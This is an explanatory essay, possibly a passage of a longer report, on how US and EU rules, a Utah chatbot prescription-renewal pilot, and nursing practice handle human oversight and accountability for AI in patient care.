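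The FDA published its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on January 29, replacing a version from January 6. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers could then avoid adding poor alternatives just to make a list, but clinicians may also find a single answer easier to accept without thinking.

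State laws on AI in patient care mostly cover communication with patients and who makes decisions. California requires clinics to label messages to patients about clinical matters if generative AI wrote them and no licensed professional has reviewed them. It also bars health insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records the AI creates. Illinois bans AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions independently. None of these laws specifies how a nurse should supervise an insulin pump.

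### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. A pump delivering norepinephrine would not be in a safe state if it simply switched off. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

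These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking products were late. According to the European Parliament, the rules for high-risk AI built into products as a safety component will apply from August 2, 2028. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says this date covers most medical devices that use AI. Until then, European device law applies to them.

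Some closed-loop systems will still fall outside the Act in 2028, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An oxygen controller with a fixed PID formula might therefore not be covered, while one that learned its dosing from patient data would be. A nurse could face a frozen signal with either controller, and the risk to the patient could be the same.

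The July amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

Device makers wanted further relief. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, reports that the Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this in May. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, is now pressing for changes through a separate revision of device law. Its complaint about duplication is reasonable, since a second set of paperwork doesn't necessarily make a ventilator safer.

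That revision is moving in the direction the industry wants. On December 3, 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements, according to the Romanian news report *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* (caleaeuropeana.ro). The committee's position, which is not yet law, also calls for hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

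### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's AI policy office can relax some rules for a company that accepts its conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections, pain medicines and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The chatbot asks the patient questions and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the chatbot handles that class alone. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions.

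Under the plan, people first approve each action, then let the software act within limits. Unlike an oxygen adjustment, a prescription renewal can usually wait a day for a doctor, so the reasons to automate it are cost and convenience. Patients who run out of a blood pressure drug because they can't get an appointment may well benefit.

Even if doctors found no serious errors in the 250 renewals they checked, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, a class of drugs with 100,000 renewals would have 1,200 serious errors. Doctronic has reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription is no longer safe.

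The American Medical Association objected that AI prescribing without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. A doctor may learn during a renewal that a patient is pregnant, has developed kidney disease or has started a drug that interacts with the old one. The chatbot can ask about these, but it depends on the patient knowing the answer. Doctors who renew prescriptions with a quick click may miss them too, so a fair trial would compare the chatbot with ordinary renewals and count the harm in each group.

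Federal rules may still apply to software that Utah permits. The FDA's 2026 guidance treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a medical device, though the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

### Nurses, developers and the charge of shifting blame

The American Nurses Association holds that AI should support nurses' judgement without replacing it, and that nurses remain accountable for the decisions they make with it. Holding them accountable is fair only if they can act on their judgement, and only a minority in the Black Book poll felt safe doing so. To gain some of that power, the New York State Nurses Association made AI an issue in its January 2026 strike at large New York City hospitals, and the contracts that followed included safeguards on its use. A contract can protect a nurse from punishment for overriding AI, which the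 FDA's guidance for manufacturers does not do.

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in the United States for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. They found that companies advertise AI agents as autonomous, but that people oversee almost everything the agents do because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability. A court may blame doctors for following harmful advice from an AI or for ignoring good advice.

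Some evidence supports developers who want fewer human checks. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than people and improve it where people were better. This fits the earlier calculation on wrong overrides.

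Some places have nobody to check the software's results. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients may be sent for more tests or sent home without a clinician seeing the image. Requiring a radiologist to approve each result would end much of the screening. Brown and Yamoah instead want patients to know that software made the decision and to be able to ask for a human review. The Chicago sleep trial suggests that few patients may ask, so a clinic could also have a radiologist recheck a random sample of the X-rays that the software classified as clear.

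Wilson and colleagues instead argue from the same evidence that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures the public without protecting anyone. They quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". European data law gives people certain protections only when a decision is fully automated, so adding a person who approves everything may remove those protections. The critics are right about such nominal checks, but they accept that "human in the loop" has a real meaning when a person supervises a machine with sensors and controls, as a nurse does with an oxygen device.

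A hospital can test whether its staff supervise a machine in name only by introducing faults in a drill and counting how many they catch in time. It can also decide in advance who is responsible for each kind of failure. On the oxygen ward, the doctor would be responsible for a badly chosen target, the manufacturer for software that accepted a frozen signal, and the hospital for an alarm that reached nobody or a shift with too few nurses to respond. The bedside nurse would be responsible for ignoring an alert they had time to act on.
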